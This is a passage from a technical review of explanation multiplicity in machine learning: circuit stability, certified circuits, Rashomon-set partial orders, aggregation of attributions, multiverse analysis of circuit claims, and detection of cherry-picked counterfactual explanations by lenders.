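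The effects vary widely. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often about half its mean. Estimating the effects from gradients, a common shortcut that avoids patching every edge, often raised the standard deviation above the mean. Averaging reduces this variation, but even a little remaining variation can change which edges are chosen. If the cut-off is 1.00 and two edges have true averages of 1.01 and 0.99, an error of 2% is enough to replace one edge with the other.

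Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original examples, with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of these circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. With newly generated or paraphrased examples, the average was about 0.8. Drawing with replacement leaves out about 37% of the distinct examples each time, which may partly explain why those circuits were less stable.

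The search settings also affected which circuit was found. In one Llama model, changing how the search combined scores and replaced activity reduced the overlap with a typical circuit to 0.09. But many circuits in this study were poor explanations. Those from the resampled datasets gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs, on average. Much of the variation is therefore between inaccurate circuits rather than between equally good alternatives.

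Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from the problem in the XOR networks. More examples or better estimates of the effects can reduce instability, but no amount of data would help researchers choose between 85 circuits that are all perfect. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 resampled datasets and reporting the average overlap. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

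That threshold is a useful warning, but it isn't conclusive. The copying circuits in the largest Pythia model overlapped by less than 0.4, yet they shared a core that worked across word frequencies. Conversely, a search that always discards the first detector of the alarm would have a perfect overlap of 1 but miss the same cause every time. Researchers should therefore report both how many edges the circuits share and how well each circuit works on the others' inputs.

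### What certified circuits guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn the idea of resampling into a mathematical guarantee. Their procedure works with any circuit search whose result does not depend on the order of the examples:

1. Make many smaller datasets by deleting each example with probability $p_{\text{del}}$.
2. Run the search on each smaller dataset.
3. Certify a component as part of the circuit if more than a share $\tau$ of the runs include it, and as outside the circuit if more than $\tau$ exclude it.
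4. Abstain on every other component, which leaves it out of the certified circuit.

The guarantee applies to any new dataset that differs from the original by at most $r$ edits, where one edit adds, removes or replaces an example:

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

With $\tau=0.9$ and $p_{\text{del}}=0.9$, $r$ is 4. Step 1 deletes all four edited examples with probability $0.9^4=0.66$, and then the edits cannot affect the search. The edits can therefore change a component's share of the votes by at most 0.34, so a share above 0.9 stays above 0.56, which is still a majority. With a fifth edit, the share could fall below half.

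This argument shows that the majority will stay the same, but not that it will still pass the 90% threshold. Suppose the search includes a component unless one odd example is present. All the runs include the component at first, but after someone adds that example, only 90% do. Rerunning the procedure would then lead to an abstention, although Anani and colleagues state that the decision is guaranteed not to change.

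A guarantee against more edits also requires a search that works on very little data. At $p_{\text{del}}=0.9$, each run uses only a tenth of the examples. At 0.5, with the same $\tau$, $r$ is 0, so there is no guarantee.

In experiments on image classifiers and GPT-2, certified circuits were often smaller and more accurate than ordinary ones. A circuit for recognising crocodiles kept neurons that respond to teeth and dropped one that responds to birds, which had presumably been included because some of the example photographs contained birds. On the language tasks, certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges with equal or better accuracy.

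The guarantee covers only small changes to the examples, not a different search method, another type of ablation or a retrained model. It also does not show that the circuit is faithful or that no other circuit would work as well. Anani and colleagues contrast their approach with recent work that certifies that a fixed circuit remains faithful under small changes to the input.

Abstaining can also remove real causes. Suppose a search on the alarm keeps $x_1$ in half of the runs and $x_2$ in the other half. Neither detector gets enough votes to enter the certified circuit, although every run found one that works. This loss is not inevitable, since accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points when Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the edges that most of their repeated searches had selected. But the alarm example is a good reason to publish the abstentions with the circuit and check whether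 any of them replace one another from run to run.

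## Combining explanations without hiding their differences

Someone who has collected a family of explanations usually needs to report something shorter. The simplest summary is an average, but averaging can erase a well-founded minority view. Laberge and colleagues demonstrate this on a problem with a known answer. They generated 1,000 random points with four features and calculated each outcome as

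$$y=-8\cos(x_1-x_2)\cos(x_1+x_2)+1.5\,x_3+\text{noise}$$

Swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ does not change the outcome, and $x_4$ has no effect on it. Five trained neural networks all had small test errors (between 0.47 and 0.62, compared with a standard deviation of 4.91 in the outcomes). SHAP was then used to explain each network's prediction at the point where every feature equals $\pi/2$.

In the noise-free formula, the cosine term equals $-4\cos 2x_1-4\cos 2x_2$, so each feature contributes separately and the exact Shapley values are easy to work out. The table compares these values with the results of three ways of combining the five explanations.

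| Feature | Exact value | Average contribution | Average rank (3 is highest) | Statements on which all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | 4.54 | 4.65 | 2.8 | more important than $x_3$ |
| $x_1$ | 4.54 | 3.90 | 2.2 | more important than $x_3$ |
| $x_3$ | 2.36 | 2.23 | 1.0 | less important than $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
| $x_4$ | 0 | −0.15 | 0.0 | none, since even its sign varies |

Both averages rank $x_2$ above $x_1$, although the two are equally important in the formula. Four of the five networks ranked $x_2$ first, while the other, which had the second-lowest error, ranked $x_1$ first. The four-to-one split is weak evidence, because a split at least this uneven would occur 37.5% of the time if each network were equally likely to rank either feature first.

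The uncertainty scores usually reported with these averages do not make this clear. The agreement score for the ranks of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 0.87 out of 1, which looks reassuring. The variances, by contrast, are highest for $x_1$ and $x_2$, which makes these features look the least reliable, even though all five networks rank both above $x_3$.

### Keeping only unanimous statements

Laberge and colleagues propose reporting only what all good models agree on:

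1. Choose a tolerance, which determines the Rashomon set.
2. Keep the features whose contribution has the same sign in every model in the set.
3. For each pair of these features, state that one is more important only if every model agrees.

The result is a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked. Here it puts $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$ but does not rank $x_1$ against $x_2$.

Requiring only a majority of models to agree on the order of two features could produce contradictions, which requiring unanimity always avoids. Suppose three models rank features as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so no single ranking fits all three majority statements.

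Laberge and colleagues also prove that if all the averaged models are within the tolerance, every unanimous ranking appears in both averages, so the partial order never contradicts them. If every model ranks $x_1$ above $x_3$, the average of the ranks does too. For contributions, the proof depends on the sign check. Suppose one feature contributes 1 in each of two models, and another contributes 2 in one and −2 in the other. The second feature is more important in both models, but its average contribution is 0. The sign check in step 2 removes such features. Any other ranking in the averages either does not hold in some good model or involves a feature whose sign differs between good models.

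Averaging can lead to the same caution with a significance test. *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends averaging at least 25 models, so that interchangeable features approach a tie. It also recommends treating the order of two features as unsettled if the gap between their averages is below 1.96 standard errors. With the five networks, the gap between $x_2$ and $x_1$ is 0.75. If the two features' contributions vary independently, the standard error is $\sqrt{(0.46+0.34)/5}=0.4$, so the gap is about 1.9 standard errors and the order is unsettled.

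The two approaches differ when a few models in a large set rank a pair differently from the rest. If 999 of 1,000 models give the same ranking, the test will normally confirm it, while the partial order leaves the pair unranked. The test is better for predicting the result of another training run, and the partial order is better for finding out whether a good model could work differently.

Averaging the five networks' SHAP values is also the right way to explain a model that averages their predictions, because SHAP values are linear. That combined model has an error of 0.42, lower than any of the five networks. If someone deployed it, 4.65 and 3.90 would be its true contributions, and it would actually rely more on $x_2$.

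### The cost of silence

A wider error tolerance admits more models, which can only reduce the number of statements they all agree on. Laberge and colleagues measure this loss by the share of possible statements, about signs and pairs of features, that remain. To predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from census data, they trained 1,000 decision trees and considered every random forest containing at least 798 of them. All these forests had an error of at most 0.17, about 0.03 above the best, and they agreed on 54% of the statements that a single model would provide.

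The statements that hold in every forest can still be useful. For one high earner, education ranked first and marital status second in every forest, but the order of age, occupation and working hours varied between forests. For someone near the decision boundary, being self-employed lowered the prediction on average but raised it in some forests, so the partial order left it out.

Readers can mistake a feature omitted from a partial order for an irrelevant one. In a study of COMPAS scores, the best-fitting model attributed part of the difference between a Black and a white defendant to race. Allowing 2% more loss admitted models in which race had the opposite effect, so race disappeared from the partial order. A reader might conclude that race made no difference, when the models disagreed about its effect. Laberge and colleagues avoid this by showing each feature's range of contributions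 next to the partial order, and anyone who publishes a partial order should do the same.

The method can seem too strict, since one model in 1,000 can block a statement by contradicting it. Laberge and colleagues reply that that model is still a good one, and that a slightly tighter tolerance would exclude it if it were worse than the rest. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the choice of tolerance very important, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how to choose it well. The method also requires checking the whole Rashomon set, which they can do for additive and kernel regression. For random forests they check only part of the set, and for neural networks they have no way to check all of it. If only five networks are compared, all five would agree by chance on the order of two interchangeable features about once in 16 attempts.

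### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Suppose $k$ explanations estimate the same quantity. Each has its own independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, and all share a bias $b$. The expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

With $b=1$ and $\sigma=2$, one explanation has an expected squared error of 5 and the average of ten has 1.4. Averaging more explanations cannot bring the expected squared error below 1.

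The five networks illustrate shared bias. At the point explained, the formula gives 10.36, but the networks predict values from 9.05 to 10.05. All five predictions are too low, so their average is also too low.

Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, used a similar argument to justify averaging different explanation methods for one model. They showed that the averaged explanation has a smaller squared error than the mean squared error of the individual methods. But it can still be worse than the best method. For example, if the true contribution is 4 and two methods return 5 and 7, their squared errors are 1 and 9, with a mean of 5. The averaged explanation, 6, has a squared error of 4, which is smaller than that mean but larger than the better method's error of 1.

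Their argument also assumes that all the methods estimate the same true explanation. In the earlier credit example, the gradient (2, 1) and the contributions (10, 8) are both exact, but their average, (6, 4.5), is neither a rate of change nor a number of points. Likewise, if one model relies only on the first of two identical thermometers and another only on the second, averaging their explanations gives each thermometer half the credit, which is wrong for both models. Sarpong and Commey's checks for substantive disagreement are therefore also worth doing before averaging.

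### Scaling and weighting different methods

Explanation methods produce numbers on different scales, so a plain average mostly reflects the method with the largest numbers. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) solves this by transforming every explanation to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. But subtracting the mean can change the signs. Contributions of 1, 2 and 3 become negative, zero and positive, although all three features raised the output. Dividing by a measure of spread, without subtracting anything, preserves the signs.

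Averaging explanations can also hide a feature's effect when its contributions have opposite signs. In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) average explanations from a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network. They point out that contributions of $v$, $v$ and $-2v$ average to 0, as if the feature had no effect in any of the models. If one model predicts a different class from the other two, they reverse the signs of its explanation before averaging. This makes the numbers comparable but hides the models' disagreement about the prediction. On all five datasets, the combined explanation was less stable under small changes to the input than the most stable single one.

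Another option is to divide each feature's average by its standard deviation, which gives less weight to features on which explanations disagree. With Laberge and colleagues' five networks, this would give about 6.9 for $x_2$, 6.7 for $x_1$ and 7.1 for $x_3$. It would put $x_3$ first, even though every network ranked it below $x_1$ and $x_2$, because the networks agreed most closely on the size of its importance. Weighting each network instead is safer, since the same weight applies to all of a network's features and any ranking shared by every network is preserved.

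Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, choose one weight per method for each prediction. The weights are non-negative, add up to 1, and minimise a chosen error score. For a large class of scores $Q$, they prove that the combined explanation satisfies

$$Q(\text{combination})=\sum_i w_i\,Q(\text{method}_i)-\text{spread}$$

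where the spread measures how much the methods differ from their combination. Differences between methods help, but an error they all share adds nothing to the spread and so remains.

The optimiser can put all the weight on one method, so the ideal weights never score worse than the best single method. On the image classifier VGG16, the plain average of seven methods changed more under small changes to the input (0.596) than the most stable single method did (0.515). Optimising the weights for stability reduced the average's score to 0.424.

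This guarantee is only useful if the score measures something that matters. An explanation that never changes is perfectly stable but contains no information about a particular prediction. Decker and colleagues use infidelity to optimise for faithfulness, but shuffled explanations sometimes did better than intact ones on that score in Selbæk and Hammer's tests.

*NormEnsembleXAI* (Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek, 2024) compared several ways of combining 12 explanation methods on photographs. In every category of quality, some single method did better than all the combinations, though a different one each time. A combination is therefore a reasonable compromise for an analyst who needs adequate results on every score, but not for one who knows which property matters. One approach trained a model to turn the 12 explanations into human-drawn outlines of the objects, so the model learned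 where the objects were, which is not necessarily what the classifier used. This approach located the objects about as well as the other combinations, but its faithfulness score was twice as bad as the average single method's.

### When voting helps

Another way to combine explanation methods is to have each one rank the parts of an image, then treat the rankings as votes. In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) studied when this works, using ten explanation methods and two types of image classifier. One of their voting rules, the Borda count, gives each part points for its position in each ranking and adds them up.

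The theory behind such rules assumes that the rankings are independent and that each is a noisy copy of one correct ranking, with larger errors exponentially less likely. Xu and colleagues did not know the correct ranking, so they used the combined ranking in its place to check the second assumption. They selected the best-scoring explanations and tested whether their distances from the combined ranking followed the assumed pattern.

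Fidelity was measured by hiding the 20 highest-ranked patches of each image. On ImageNet photographs, the best single method scored 0.34, a Borda count of all ten methods scored 0.35, and a Borda count of only the selected explanations scored 0.31 (lower is better). The other voting rules also did better when they combined only the selected explanations. But the best single method beat every combination on a related ImageNet score, which is based on how often hiding the patches changes the predicted class (0.34, compared with 0.37 for the best combination).

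Selection clearly improved fidelity, but it is unclear whether this was because the selected explanations matched the theory or simply because selection removed poor ones. Separating these effects would require comparing the selected explanations with equally good ones that fail the test.

Xu and colleagues also found that training models on separate parts of the data, to make their explanations more independent, made no meaningful difference. Shared bias may still be harmful, because models trained on different data can share an architecture and flawed explanation methods.

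Sometimes the disagreement between explanations is the result that matters. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) gives the example of an image model whose explanations look stable with one method and unstable with another. Nobody could tell from an average score which result to use when deciding whether to deploy the model.

### RashomonLLM

Instead of combining numbers, Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, combines explanations written in ordinary language. The method, RashomonLLM, gives a language model three roles:

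1. **Explain.** The language model reads examples with known outcomes and writes rules that might account for them.
2. **Predict.** It applies the rules to other cases.
3. **Reflect.** It examines the wrong predictions and revises the rules.

The loop repeats until the error stops falling. One test involved predicting which live streams people would click on. Among other conditions, the first rules required the user to have an expensive phone. Reflection showed that people who often clicked did so whatever their phone cost. Dropping this condition gave the largest improvement, raising accuracy on held-out cases from 66.8% to 74.7%.

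Li produced different explanations by rewording the starting prompt and hiding a random 20% of the features in each round. Finally, Li split the explanations into separate claims and kept those that appeared in more than half of the explanations.

Li calls an explanation faithful if it is close to the true relationship between the features and the outcome in the data, whether or not it matches the computation inside the language model. A rule could therefore be faithful because it describes customers correctly, even if the language model ignored it when making its prediction.

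### What the theorems assume

The paper's first theorem shows that if an explanation is wrong in some region of the data, its predictions get worse when more future cases come from that region. Li concludes that no single explanation is safe, but acknowledges that the final summary is also a single explanation. Li replies that combining explanations shrinks the region of error, which is true only if the explanations are wrong in different places.

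The second theorem states that a sufficiently faithful explanation leads to nearly the best possible predictions. RashomonLLM needs the reverse, because it selects explanations by how well they predict. Li therefore assumes that

$$L(f_E)-L(f^*)\ \ge\ \psi\big(d(E,E_S)\big)$$

Here $L(f_E)$ is the error of a model guided by explanation $E$, $L(f^*)$ is the lowest achievable error, and $d(E,E_S)$ is the distance between $E$ and the true explanation $E_S$. The function $\psi$ starts at 0 and increases. If the model guided by $E$ reaches the lowest achievable error, the left side is 0, so the distance between $E$ and the true explanation must be 0 too.

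The example of the identical thermometers contradicts this assumption. If the first thermometer determines the outcome, the explanation "the outcome depends on the second thermometer" is false but predicts just as well as the true one. The assumption therefore excludes cases where different explanations fit the data equally well, which are the cases that make a family of explanations necessary. The third theorem depends on this assumption to establish that faithful and useful explanations exist.

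The fourth theorem states that RashomonLLM can find every such explanation, or one arbitrarily close to it. But Li assumes that the loop's possible end points come arbitrarily close to every explanation in the set, which is nearly the same statement. The theorem also assumes that each update brings any two explanations closer together. In the live-stream test, the changes between successive versions shrank from 0.79 to 0.31, 0.11 and 0.04. This shows that one run settled, but not that runs from different starting points would converge.

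### The credit example and the accuracy results

Li illustrates the need for several explanations with simulated credit scores, calculated from an applicant's credit history, inquiries, late payments and use of available credit. Five types of model were all accurate, and Li used SHAP to measure each feature's average importance:

| Model | Inquiries | History | Late payments | Credit use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
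| True formula | 37.5 | 31.3 | 24.0 | 25.0 |
| Random forest | 35.8 | 29.6 | 22.4 | 24.0 |
| Support vector machine | 35.6 | 27.7 | 22.9 | 22.7 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 36.5 | 30.5 | 23.4 | 23.8 |
| Convolutional network | 37.8 | 35.4 | 25.4 | 22.6 |
| Recurrent network | 41.8 | 31.4 | 22.1 | 23.7 |

In this example, the sizes of the contributions vary between the five models, but all five rank inquiries first and history second. Only the order of the last two features differs, and these are almost equally important in the true formula. A partial order would rank five of the six pairs of features and leave only this pair unranked.

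The accuracy results are stronger. RashomonLLM predicted which bank customers would leave with 92.1% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for the winning entry in a public competition. On the live-stream data, with equal numbers of clicks and non-clicks, Li also tested parts of the method separately:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model without explanations, single pass | 65.0% |
| Full loop with irrelevant text in place of explanations | 71.1% |
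| RashomonLLM with one explanation | 75.5% |
| Best specialised click-prediction model | 76.1% |
| RashomonLLM with 50 explanations | 77.1% |
| RashomonLLM with 100 explanations | 77.1% |

The content of the explanations clearly helps, since irrelevant text does much worse. Using 50 explanations instead of one adds another 1.6 percentage points, enough to overtake the specialised model. This is good evidence that combining explanations can improve predictions, but it is not evidence that the explanations are faithful to the language model or that the final summary preserves real alternatives.

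The majority rule is likely to remove some alternatives. For the five networks, it would keep the claim "$x_2$ is more important than $x_1$", which has 80% support, and discard the conflicting claim. RashomonLLM already counts how many explanations support each claim, so it could easily report these counts and list any claims that contradict the summary.

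## Checking whether a claim depends on the analyst's choices

The number of explanations that support a claim depends on which explanations the analyst collected. An analyst who always uses the same method, threshold and ablation may find unanimous support for a claim that a colleague with equally reasonable settings would reject. Psychologists address this problem with multiverse analysis, in which they list every defensible specification, run them all, and report how often the conclusion holds.

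### How multiverse analysis works

Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They reanalysed a survey of 275 women, which had led its authors to conclude that fertility affects religiosity differently in single women and in women in relationships (p = 0.012). The reanalysis varied five choices that the authors had made when preparing the data:

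| Choice | Reasonable options |
|---|---|
| Which days of the menstrual cycle count as high and low fertility | 5 |
| How to estimate when the next period starts | 2 |
| Whether women who are dating one partner count as single, as in a relationship, or not at all | 3 |
| Whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and how to identify them | 3 |
| Whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates | 2 |

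These options give 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, of which 60 are inconsistent. Only 7 of the remaining 120 (6%) produced a significant result (p below 0.05), about what chance would produce if there were no effect. The published result therefore depended on an unusual combination of choices. The analyses do not prove that the effect is absent, and they are not 120 independent tests, because they all use the same women.

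A multiverse analysis can also show which choices affect the result most. Researchers often do this by fitting a regression that predicts the result from the choices, but *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) warns that the regression can rank the choices wrongly if it fits the results badly. A simpler check is to fix one choice and see how much the results still vary.

The hardest step is deciding which specifications to include. Short and colleagues (2026), in the guide *Multicurious*, note that analysts' choices are often defensible but seldom follow from a strong theory, so analysts can rarely derive the list from theory. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) adds that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide a real effect. Suppose ten sound specifications all support a claim. Adding 40 careless ones, half of which support it, reduces the share in support from 100% to 60%. Analysts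 can also add or omit specifications to get the result they want. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) therefore recommends having many other researchers help build the list.

### Settings that change a circuit's score

Circuit research involves many such choices. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which chooses between two names, as in the sentence about Mary and John. The circuit's faithfulness score is the share of the model's margin between the right and the wrong name that remains after researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. The circuit's discoverers had reported 87%. With other reasonable settings, the score could exceed 100%, meaning a larger margin than the full model's, or fall below 0%, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the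 right one.

Three settings had clear effects. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the score. Ablating at every word position, rather than only at those outside the circuit, lowered it. Replacing activity with values from a single altered prompt tended to give lower scores than using an average over many prompts.

The circuit's score also depended on whether the margins were averaged before or after being converted to percentages. For example, if the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5, averaging the margins first gives 2.25/2.5 = 90%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. The original study averaged the margins first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first.

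Some of these settings have a correct value. For example, researchers who describe a circuit as a set of connections should test it by ablating connections. Other settings change which question the test answers. Setting a component's activity to zero removes everything it contributes, including any information that the next word should be a name. Replacing the activity with an average over similar prompts keeps what those prompts have in common and removes only what distinguishes them. Zeros therefore suit the question "How does the model produce this name?", while averages suit "Given that a name comes next, how does the model choose which one?"

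Miller and colleagues confirmed this with a tiny model built by hand to run a known algorithm. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. A circuit needs that connection if researchers ablate with zeros, but not if they swap in activity from another input. Three search algorithms had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but Miller and colleagues found that all three had perfectly recovered the circuit that matched the type of ablation the algorithms used.

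Before running a multiverse analysis, an analyst should fix every setting that the written question determines and vary only the choices it leaves open. Otherwise, some of the apparent instability will come from correct answers to different questions.

### Flip rate and modal share

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measures how much a claim varies across specifications in two ways. The paper's title refers to variation across analysts' choices, unlike the narrower use of the term by Hwang and colleagues. The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, chosen at random, lead to different claims. The modal share is the proportion of specifications that lead to the commonest claim. If $N$ specifications produce a claim, and $n_c$ of them produce claim $c$, then

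$$\text{flip rate}=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)},\qquad \text{modal share}=\frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Suppose six of ten specifications attribute a behaviour to a model's early layers, three to its late layers and one to its middle layers. The modal share is 6/10 = 0.6. The flip rate is

$$1-\frac{6\times5+3\times2+1\times0}{10\times9}=1-\frac{36}{90}=0.6$$

Counting pairs gives the same result, since 6 × 3 + 6 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 27 of the 45 pairs disagree.

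The two measures are equal here by coincidence. If the other four specifications all agreed, the modal share would still be 0.6, but the flip rate would fall to 0.53. If each of the four gave a different claim, the flip rate would rise to 0.67. The highest possible flip rate depends on the number of possible claims. With many specifications, it is about 0.5 for two possible claims and 0.89 for nine, so flip rates are hard to compare between studies that allow different numbers of claims.

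### One model, one task and 15,840 specifications

Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about one model using the same software. The model was GPT-2 small and the task was choosing between the two names. Mahale took every option from published work and committed to the analysis plan before running it:

- seven scoring objectives for the circuit search
- seven types of ablation
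- four kinds of altered prompt, for the five ablation types that use them
- four metrics for evaluating the circuit
- three thresholds
- two sets of prompt templates
- five random seeds, which determine the example prompts

These make 18,480 specifications. Every run with one of the objectives crashed, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of those, and the other 7,561 produced a claim.

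A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. The statement gave where in the model the circuit was concentrated (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it was spread (sparse, moderate or distributed), so there were nine possible claims.

In 73.2% of pairs, the two specifications gave different claims. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of specifications. The second most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5% and locates the same behaviour at the other end of the model. Mahale calls a claim "filable" if its modal share, the percentage of specifications that give its most common version, reaches a chosen level. No claim reached the most lenient level in the study, 80%. Even a much vaguer statement about the input, with only two possible versions, had a modal share of 72.9%.

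The 7,561 specifications are not a balanced sample of the original list. Almost every specification that used comprehensiveness as its metric produced a claim, but 78% of those that used sufficiency did not. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the claims, although only 25% of the planned specifications used it. If "no circuit found" also counts as a result, it is the most common one, and the share of "early layers, distributed" falls to 20%.

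The table shows how the flip rate changes when one thing stays fixed. For comparison, Mahale also generated random circuits of the same sizes.

| What stays fixed | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Random seed | 73.1% | – |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% | – |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% | – |
| Circuit size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Circuit size, with claims about layers only | 27.1% | 38.2% |

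No single choice accounts for most of the disagreement, so Mahale concludes that a regulator could not solve the problem by standardising one choice. But the combination of ablation type and altered prompt accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale). Because circuit size strongly affects the claim, fixing both might help much more than fixing either alone. A well-written question would usually fix several choices, but the table fixes only one at a time.

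### Why circuit size matters so much

Circuit size results from the other choices, and it varied from 10 to 10,000 edges in a model with 32,491. At fixed size, the discovered circuits are more stable than random ones, which shows that the searches find something about the model. Pooling all sizes misleadingly makes the discovered circuits look less stable than random ones, because a random circuit with 1,000 edges or more touches every component in the model and so always leads to the same claim.

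The two most common claims also contradict each other partly because they describe circuits of different sizes. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to a single claim at each size. Judging by the study's counts, that claim was almost certainly "early layers, distributed", and these circuits account for most of its support. A sparse circuit, by contrast, involves only a few components. An analyst who reports that a third of the model's connections are involved and one who reports ten key connections are not really giving competing versions of the same explanation.

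But the 27.5% figure understates the remaining disagreement for most sizes. It is an average over pairs of circuits of equal size, and many of those pairs are very large circuits whose results never differ. For circuits with up to 2,000 edges, which are small enough to be useful as explanations, the flip rate ranged from 34% to 58%, depending on size. Analysts who agreed on a size in this range would still often disagree about what to report.

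The study covers one small model and one task, so it does not show how often claims would flip for larger models or other behaviours. As of August 2026, Mahale had registered a plan to repeat the analysis on Pythia-160m but had not yet run it. The flip rate also weights every specification equally, although analysts prefer some settings to others.

### Whether the circuits are one mechanism sampled differently

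Different circuits might be interchangeable versions of one mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded for a copying task in Pythia models. The flip rate would then mostly reflect which version each search returned. This is a serious objection to reading the flip rate as disagreement about how the model works.

Mahale tested this by recording which examples each circuit answered correctly. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of examples on average. Some of that agreement is expected by chance. If two unrelated circuits are each right 70% of the time, they will agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of examples. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

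$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{agreement expected by chance}}{1-\text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In Mahale's study, it was 0.015, which corresponds to a chance agreement of about 59.7%. Knowing which examples one circuit gets right therefore barely helps predict which examples another gets right. The circuits are not interchangeable when they run on their own.

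This result doesn't establish that the model contains several mechanisms. The circuits' accuracy ranged from 51% to 95%, depending on their size. If a correct answer means preferring the right name to the wrong one, 51% is no better than guessing, and two circuits that answer at random will have a kappa of 0 even if neither contains a working mechanism. Accurate circuits are harder to dismiss, but they make few errors, and those errors could come from what the ablation does to the rest of the network. Two damaged copies of the same mechanism might fail on different examples.

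The two studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the words in the input, while Mahale changed the search and the ablation. One method may keep finding versions of the same mechanism, while different methods may isolate different parts of the network. A better test would compare only accurate circuits of similar size, found with different settings, and swap internal activity between runs to see whether the circuits use the same intermediate information. Until someone does this, an analyst can report that the circuits behave differently in isolation, but not that the intact model has several ways of doing the task.

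### Choosing an explanation to hide something

The freedom to choose an explanation also helps people who want to hide how a model works. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender who tells a rejected woman that she would have been accepted with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but the model would also have accepted her if she had been a man. The lender claims to prefer explanations that change the fewest features, yet shows her the one that changes two features instead of the one that changes only her sex.

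This definition of cherry-picking has three parts: the models and explanation methods considered, the set of explanations they produce for a case, and a rule that ranks those explanations. Presenting any explanation other than the top-ranked one is cherry-picking. Motive is not part of the definition, so a lender who skips the top explanation because the applicant could never act on it is also cherry-picking, unless the ranking rule already accounts for whether the applicant can act on an explanation.

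A dishonest lender can get around the definition by choosing the ranking rule after seeing the explanations, which Hinns and colleagues call "omittance". In another of their examples, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 has five counterfactuals, including these two:

| Counterfactual | Features changed | Distance after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Income €28,000, male | 2 | 1.04 |
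| Income €26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 1.02 |

The first is best if the rule is to change the fewest features. The second is best if the rule is to minimise distance, with each number scaled from 0 to 1 and each change of category counted as 1. Both rules are common and easy to defend, so a lender who wants to avoid mentioning gender can announce the second.

Earlier research on deception through explanations concentrated on fairwashing, or using explanations to make a model look fairer than it is. As Hinns and colleagues recount, much of this work examined simple models trained to imitate a complicated one. Many simple models can imitate it about equally well, so a company can publish the one that looks fairest. A company can also build a model that discriminates on real cases but not on the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP create, which often look unlike real cases. The model's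 explanations then appear unbiased. A lender can cherry-pick explanations without building a special model, and every explanation it shows can be true.

### How much an outsider can detect

Hinns and colleagues used census data, a random forest and DiCE to test whether an auditor could detect a company selectively choosing counterfactual explanations. The simulated company secretly avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor's ability to detect this depended on how much the company disclosed.

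An auditor who has the model, code, seeds and ranking rule can rerun everything. When the company claimed to choose the closest counterfactual, the deception showed up because some of its explanations were not the closest. When it claimed to choose the counterfactual that changed the fewest features, none of the first ten cases revealed the deception, but eight of the first 100 did. If 8% of cases reveal it, a random sample of ten has a 43% chance of missing all of them, and an auditor needs to sample 36 cases to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

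Without the seeds, the auditor can only compare the explanations' quality with what the method normally produces. Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE with and without the secret restriction, varying the seeds of the model and of the search. In 25 of 100 matched pairs, the restricted explanations changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted ones, so they looked better. DiCE stops at the first counterfactual that works, and variation between seeds was often larger than the effect of the deception.

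Detection is nearly impossible with only the explanations, because any of them could have come from some model and method. It can be possible when the company claims to use a simple model. For example, in a linear model without interactions, being male either always raises the score or always lowers it. If some rejected women would have been accepted if they were men, and some rejected men would have been accepted if they were women, no such model could have produced the decisions.

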